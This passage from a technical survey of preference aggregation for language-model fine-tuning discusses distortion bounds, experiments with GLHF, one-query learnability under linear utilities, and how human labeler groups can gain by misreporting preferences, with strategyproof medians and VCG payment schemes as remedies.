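Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the rescaled ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, the ratings came from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over repeated splits of the data.

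| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, using memberships | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Von Neumann winner for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using the memberships clearly helped. On the coffee data, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised average utility but made some groups worse off, so for the worst-served group no training (the last row) was better. GLHF's advantage over that baseline is only 0.04. Equal probabilities did badly in the second test, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

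In these runs, the simulated people always picked the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. $F(\beta)$ is then infinite too, so the theory gives no guarantee. Results were similar at $\beta=4$, with 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for the von Neumann winner. With very noisy answers ($\beta$ of 1 or less) and random pairs, GLHF did slightly worse on the coffee data than equal probabilities.

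The training set was also far too small for the bound to explain the results. It had about 3,000 people, so $\varepsilon_k$ is about 3.2 for a group that makes up a tenth of them, but a margin can't exceed 1. The choice of groups may have helped as well, since the researchers used a reserved sample to pick some groups whose preferences differed from the average.

### One question can be enough for the average

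Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, in their model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This result seems to contradict the distortion bound.

Each person has a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 and values a response with features $\phi$ at $\theta^\top\phi$. A comparison of two responses is described by a direction $q$ in feature space, the first response's features minus the second's. The person picks the first response exactly when $\theta^\top q \ge 0$. The learner may ask about any direction and chooses one at random for each person.

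The directions to which a person answers yes form a half-sphere centered on $\theta$, so their average points toward $\theta$. Counting a no as zero, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta^\top q\ge0\}\,q\big] = c_d\,\theta, \qquad c_d \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}.$$

Because the constant $c_d$ is the same for everyone, the learner can estimate the average weight vector $\bar\theta$ by averaging the directions that received a yes across the whole population and dividing by $c_d$. The learner needs only $\bar\theta$ to compute the average utility of any response, $\bar\theta^\top\phi$. Dividing by $c_d$ magnifies the noise by about $\sqrt d$, so estimating $\bar\theta$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ people. With 100 features and an error of 0.1, that is 10,000 people, ignoring constants and a logarithm.

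One comparison per person is not enough to optimize objectives that depend on inequality. Suppose half the population has weights close to $\theta$ and the other half close to $-\theta$. Every question splits the population evenly, whatever $\theta$ is. A response with features along $\theta$ delights one half and upsets the other, while a response at right angles to $\theta$ leaves nearly everyone indifferent. Both responses have an average utility of zero, and we cannot tell from the answers which is which.

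Asking each person for two comparisons solves this, because the learner can see which answers came from the same person. In the divided population, a person asked about two directions close to $\theta$ nearly always gives the same answer to both. Ge and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate the spread of utilities for any response, and then maximize average utility minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation. Their bound on the welfare error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of people, so halving it takes 16 times as many people, compared with four times as many when the goal is average utility alone.

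In principle, two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights, and hence any welfare function of the utilities. The average and the spread alone approximate Nash welfare well. If everyone's utility lies between 1 and 4, they determine the average logarithm of utility to within 0.04. Finer details take many more people to estimate. With 100 features, the bound for the third moment, which captures skewness, is at least $10^{22}$ people with two answers each. One question that asks whether a preference is strong can replace two plain ones for almost any definition of "strong", but Ge and colleagues give no bound on the number of people needed in that case.

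### Why the two results agree

The models behind the two results differ in four ways.

| | Distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues | One-question result of Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Anything between 0 and 1 for each response | Linear in known features |
| Strength of preference | Can differ between people | Weights have length 1 for everyone |
| Questions | Pairs from a fixed list of responses | Any direction in feature space |
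| Answers | Bradley–Terry noise | No noise |

They differ because the half-sphere argument assumes that the weights have a fixed length and that we can ask about any direction, not because of noise. If everyone's answers have the same Bradley–Terry noise, the argument still works by symmetry, with a different constant in place of $c_d$.

The group of 100 shows why. Suppose the first feature separates A from B and a second feature measures something else, such as length. The 18 people who care a great deal about A have weights $(1, 0)$. The 82 who slightly prefer B must also have weights with norm 1, so they must care about the second feature too, and their weights are $(-0.1, 0.995)$. If the learner asks only about A and B, 82% pick B. If the comparisons cover all directions, the 82 answer mostly by the second feature, and their preference for B rarely decides their answers. The learner then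 recovers the average weights $(0.098, 0.816)$ and correctly concludes that A is better by 0.098.

This fails without the fixed length. If the 82 people had weights $(-0.1, 0)$, cared about nothing else and answered without noise, they would give the same answers as people with weights $(-1, 0)$. The learner would estimate the average of the first weight as $-0.64$ and choose B. Fixing the length is therefore a decision to count everyone's preferences equally overall, and that decision has to come from outside the data. In the setting of Gölz and colleagues, some people are more affected than others.

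Noise can even help when the strength of preference varies. The logistic curve is almost straight for small reward gaps, so a response's share of wins reflects the average gap. Suppose rewards are linear and the learner can find two responses that differ in the same way as A and B, but by a tenth as much. The 18 people then pick the A-like response 61% of the time, and the 82 pick it 49% of the time. It wins 51.1% overall and is correctly ranked first, whereas B won the original comparison. With about 8,400 people, that share is two standard errors above one half.

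This works only if such responses exist and everyone's answers to nearly identical responses follow the same logistic curve. Neither condition is safe to assume in practice, because two nearly identical texts may differ mainly in ways the features don't capture, and people who see no real difference may pick whichever comes first.

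## When people answer strategically

Every bound so far assumes that a group's answers follow its true reward function. A group that knows how the learner will use its answers may do better by answering as if it had a different one. A learning method is *strategyproof* if no group can gain in this way, whatever the other groups do. Let $D_m$ be the data group $m$ supplies when it answers by its true reward function, $D'_m$ the data it supplies when it answers by any other, and $D_{-m}$ the other groups' data. The condition is

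$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_m(\hat\pi(D_m, D_{-m}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_m(\hat\pi(D'_m, D_{-m}))\big],$$

where $V_m$ is the group's true value on both sides. A method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if the gain from lying is never more than $\varepsilon$.

### Which lies pay

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-group example for utilitarian welfare. Response A is worth 1/2 to each group, while B is worth 3/4 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, so A has the higher average. Group 1 prefers B by 1/4 and, if it answers honestly, picks B 56% of the time. If it picks B 68% of the time instead, the learner infers a gap of 3/4. This outweighs group 2's preference for A, which is 1/2, so the learner chooses B. Group 1 gains 1/4 and group 2 loses 1/2. A group can exaggerate its preference just by answering more consistently,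 and the learner can't detect this because a group whose preference was that strong would give the same answers.

Under max-min welfare, a group can benefit from understating how strong its preferences are. In the earlier example, group 1 values A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and group 2 values them at 0, 1/2 and 1, with each group's least-liked response set to zero. If group 1 answers as if all its reward gaps were $g$ times their true size, it appears to get little from any policy. The learner then shifts the policy in group 1's favor, and group 1's true value rises to $1/(1+g)$.

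| Claimed gap between A and C (true gap 1) | Group 1 picks A over C | True value to group 1 | True value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 52% | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A group that answers almost at random gets nearly everything.

If the levels come from a linear model instead, a group can directly claim to be badly off. In the max-min example of Kleine Buening and colleagues, A is worth 1/2 to both groups, and B is worth 3/4 to group 1 and 3/8 to group 2. If both groups report honestly, the learner chooses A. If group 1 claims that A is worth nothing to it, a learner restricted to a single response switches to B, while a learner that can randomize chooses B only 4/7 of the time. But if group 1 also claims that B is worth only 3/8 to it, it never looks better off than group 2, so even the learner that can randomize maximizes group 1's claimed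 reward and always chooses B.

Rescaling a group's rewards does not affect the policy that maximizes Nash welfare measured from each group's least-liked response, but a group can still gain by lying about its reward for that response. In the earlier case, with rewards of (3, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B and (−2, −1) for D, the best mixture chooses A a quarter of the time. If group 1 pretends that D is worth 0 to it, the learner chooses A three quarters of the time, and group 1's true value rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

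Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one dishonest group can destroy nearly all the welfare that the pessimistic utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues would otherwise achieve. In their construction, response A gives every group except group 1 a small benefit. Response B is worth almost nothing to anybody but scores high on a feature that nobody cares about. Group 1 slightly prefers B, so it claims to care about that feature as much as the learner's limit on the weights allows, and the learner chooses B instead of A.

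They put the loss at nearly the largest possible reward, but they sum the groups' rewards even though they define welfare as an average. Averaging makes the loss smaller by a factor of $M$. In general, the learner switches only if the claimed gap exceeds the other groups' total loss. With accurate estimates and rewards between −1 and 1, one liar can therefore lower average welfare by at most $2/M$. Under max-min welfare, the loss need not shrink as groups are added. In the last row of the table, the minimum falls from 0.50 to 0.09, and it would still do so if a hundred more honest groups shared group 2's preferences.

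### What exact honesty costs

A learner could ignore how strongly groups claim to feel, but this has a price. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least

$$\frac{M-1}{M}$$

in average welfare, even with unlimited data. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ten groups, that is a loss of 0.9.

The proof turns the learner into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, any deterministic, strategyproof voting rule under which at least three alternatives can win has a dictator, a fixed voter who always gets their favorite. Suppose each of the $M$ groups has its own favorite response, worth 1 to that group and almost nothing to the others, and one compromise response is worth nearly 1 to everyone. The compromise has an average reward near 1, but the dictator's favorite averages only about $1/M$.

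When no reward is negative, the learner can pick a group at random and give the response that group likes best. Nobody can gain by lying, and the expected average reward is at least $1/M$ of the best possible average.

For randomized policies, the proof has a gap. It relies on a theorem that every strategyproof voting rule with lotteries is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed alternatives. That theorem requires honesty to be the best strategy for every strength of preference consistent with a ranking, but the proof shows this for only one set of reward sizes per ranking. A rule that responds to strength of preference need not be such a mixture. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for people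 who compare lotteries by expected utility.

### A median instead of an average

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the average feature vectors of the available policies fill a box, so a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's weights separately and put a confidence set around each estimate.
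2. Choose one weight vector from each set and take the median of each coordinate across groups. Do this for every possible choice, which gives a set of plausible medians.
3. Score each policy by its lowest reward over that set, and return the policy with the highest score.

Suppose first that the learner knows the reported weights exactly. When the feasible set is a box, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so a majority vote decides each feature. If a group likes a feature and the median is positive, the group already has what it wants. If the median is negative, most groups dislike the feature, and the group can't change the median by exaggerating how much it likes the feature. Falsely claiming to dislike the feature could only hurt the group.

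Without the box, a group can manipulate the same median by misreporting its weights. Suppose A has features (1/2, 1/2), B has features (3/4, 0), and three groups have weights (1, 0.4), (2, 0.6) and (0.5, 1). The median weights are (1, 0.6), which favor A by 0.05. Group 1 prefers B by 0.05. If it reports its first weight as 2, the median becomes (2, 0.6) and B wins, although A has the higher average reward. Real responses often involve such trade-offs between features, since adding detail usually makes a response longer.

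Estimation error also weakens the guarantee. When a median weight is close to zero, noise or the pessimistic scoring can reverse its sign, and a group may gain by shading its answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is at most

$$C\,\kappa_m\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_m$ is large if some policy uses features that group $m$'s comparisons cover poorly. Earlier coverage coefficients involved only the best policy, but a lie can lead the learner to any policy, so here the data must cover all of them. A group cannot change its own $\kappa_m$ by lying, because the coefficient depends on which responses the group compared and not on its answers.

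### What the median loses

For honest groups, the stated bound on the loss in average welfare is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(M/\delta)}{M}} \;+\; C\,M\,\kappa^\star\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^\star$ measures how well every group's data cover the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for groups that follow any strategy at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the others do.

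The first term is wrong for many populations. It comes from a lemma stating that the median of the groups' weights approaches their average as $M$ grows, provided the weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails. That holds for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the earlier example, 18 people value A at 1 and 82 value B at 0.1. If each person is a group, the median person prefers B by 0.1, so the algorithm chooses B, although A's average utility is higher by 0.098. The loss is the same with 1,800 and 8,200 people. The proof bounds the chance that a weight exceeds the mean by some amount $t$ and then treats that chance as well below one half, which fails when $t$ is small.

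A rule that gives no extra weight to people who claim to care ten times as much protects against false claims, but it also causes a loss when the claims are true.

Even for symmetric populations, adding groups shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. With 100 features, $\delta = 0.05$, and constants and coverage set to 1, bringing both terms below 0.1 takes about 150,000 groups and 250 trillion comparisons from each. The factor $M$ in the second term is probably avoidable, because if every group's estimated weight on a feature is within $e$ of its true weight, the median estimate is within $e$ of the true median, however many groups there are.

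### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make it worthwhile for people to answer honestly, without discarding how strong their preferences are. In the scheme of Park and colleagues, people report a probability for each response to express how much they like it, instead of comparing responses. The learner pools these probabilities into a single distribution.

Their example has two answers and a pooling rule that takes the lowest reported probability for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. One labeler's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4), and all the others report (0.2, 0.8). If the first labeler reports honestly, the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If that labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the minimums are 3/15 and 2/15, and the pooled opinion matches the labeler's true opinion of (0.6, 0.4). The number of other labelers makes no difference,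 because the lowest probability for the second answer comes from the false report. As in the max-min examples, the labeler gains by pretending to be dissatisfied.

To remove the incentive, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their participation does to others. Let $P_i$ be labeler $i$'s report and $d(P_i,q)$ a measure of how far the pooled opinion $q$ is from it. The rule chooses the $q$ that minimizes the total distance $\sum_i d(P_i,q)$, and labeler $i$ pays

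$$c_i = \sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j, q) \;-\; \min_{q'}\sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j, q').$$

The second sum does not depend on labeler $i$'s report. So labeler $i$ wants to minimize the total distance from $q$ to their true opinion and to everyone else's reports. If labeler $i$ reports honestly, the rule minimizes that total.

Suppose there are only two labelers, with opinions (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and let $d$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the pooled opinion from a report. The best pooled opinion is then the plain average of the reports.

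| Second labeler's report | Pooled opinion | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The lie still produces the desired pooled opinion, but it costs more than it is worth.

Park and colleagues give a suitable distance for each power-mean pooling rule with a finite exponent. The minimum rule in their example is the limit as the exponent goes to $-\infty$, where this distance becomes infinite for any disagreement, so the charge does not fix the problem for that rule.

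The scheme also assumes that people want the pooled opinion to match their own, measured by the same $d$ and in the same units as the charge. This may not hold for a labeler who cares about the model's answers. Someone who rates the first answer slightly higher might want the model to give it every time, not 60% of the time. The developer must also be able to collect the charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect it through taxes, or a company by adjusting what it pays labelers.

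Payments also work when groups report whole reward functions. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study fine-tuning that maximizes total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty spreads probability over many responses, so a group can benefit from a small lie. They prove that without payments, a group whose rewards are all positive but not all equal can always gain by lowering its reported reward for the response it likes least. Suppose group 1 values A at 1 and C at 0.5, group 2 values only C, at 1, the original model picks each half the time, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Group 1 can raise the chance of A from 27% to 50% by reporting a reward of 0 for C. VCG payments make honesty the best strategy, or nearly so when the reported rewards contain errors.

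*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, accepted at a 2026 conference, computes such payments from comparisons alone. With $K$ comparisons from each participant, nobody can gain more than about $d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/K}$ by lying. Limiting that gain to 0.1 with $d = 100$ features and $\delta = 0.05$ takes about 3 million comparisons from each participant. The guarantee covers only the total cost to all participants and requires known noise levels.

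### Honesty without payments in 2026

Wojtowicz and colleagues study prompts with two possible responses. Each person votes on each prompt, and switching a vote to a response never lowers the chance of that response. A vote on one prompt doesn't affect the others, so each person does best by voting honestly. The median requires features that a policy can set independently, and separate prompts provide this independence automatically.

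Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person, is one such rule. In the group of 100, it answers A 18% of the time, for an average utility of 0.10. A coin flip achieves 0.13 and the best policy 0.18. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over a coin flip and prove that random dictatorship cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the optimal gain. The loss was limited on four datasets of human choices, but in the one where 2,387 people compared language-model responses, some people did worse than under a coin flip.

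They also show that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if people answer without noise and the deployed model faces the same pairs, choosing between the responses at random in the proportions it learned. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that annotators can gain by lying when pooled training follows the Borda rule. The results differ because the policies use the reward differently. In the earlier example with nine groups, X and Y tied for the highest pooled reward. If one of the four groups that rank the responses X, Y, Z reports X, Z, Y instead, Y's average win rate falls from 5/9 to 1/2. A policy that always gives the highest-reward response then chooses X.

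*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) has a different objective. To encourage honesty, the platform gives more weight to workers whose answers prove correct, for example when road sensors later confirm a traffic jam. This promotes accuracy on questions with a right answer, but does not help when groups want different things.

*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) studies choosing a location in a plane, under objectives ranging from total distance to the largest distance for any one person. The coordinate-wise median gives a total distance at most $\sqrt2$ times the optimum, and the factor approaches 2 as the objective approaches the largest distance. These factors are small partly because everyone's loss rises with distance at the same rate, so no minority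 can care ten times as much as the majority.

None of these results guarantees honest comparisons for Nash or max-min welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize average welfare subject to welfare floors, including the max-min level, but they treat this separately from honesty. A floor gives groups the same reason to lie as max-min welfare does. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.4, an honest group 2 gets C 40% of the time. If it answers as if C were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the learner must choose C 80% of the time. Requiring only that group 2 do at least as well as under the current model prevents this lie, because halving all of group 2's rewards doesn't change which policies meet that requirement.
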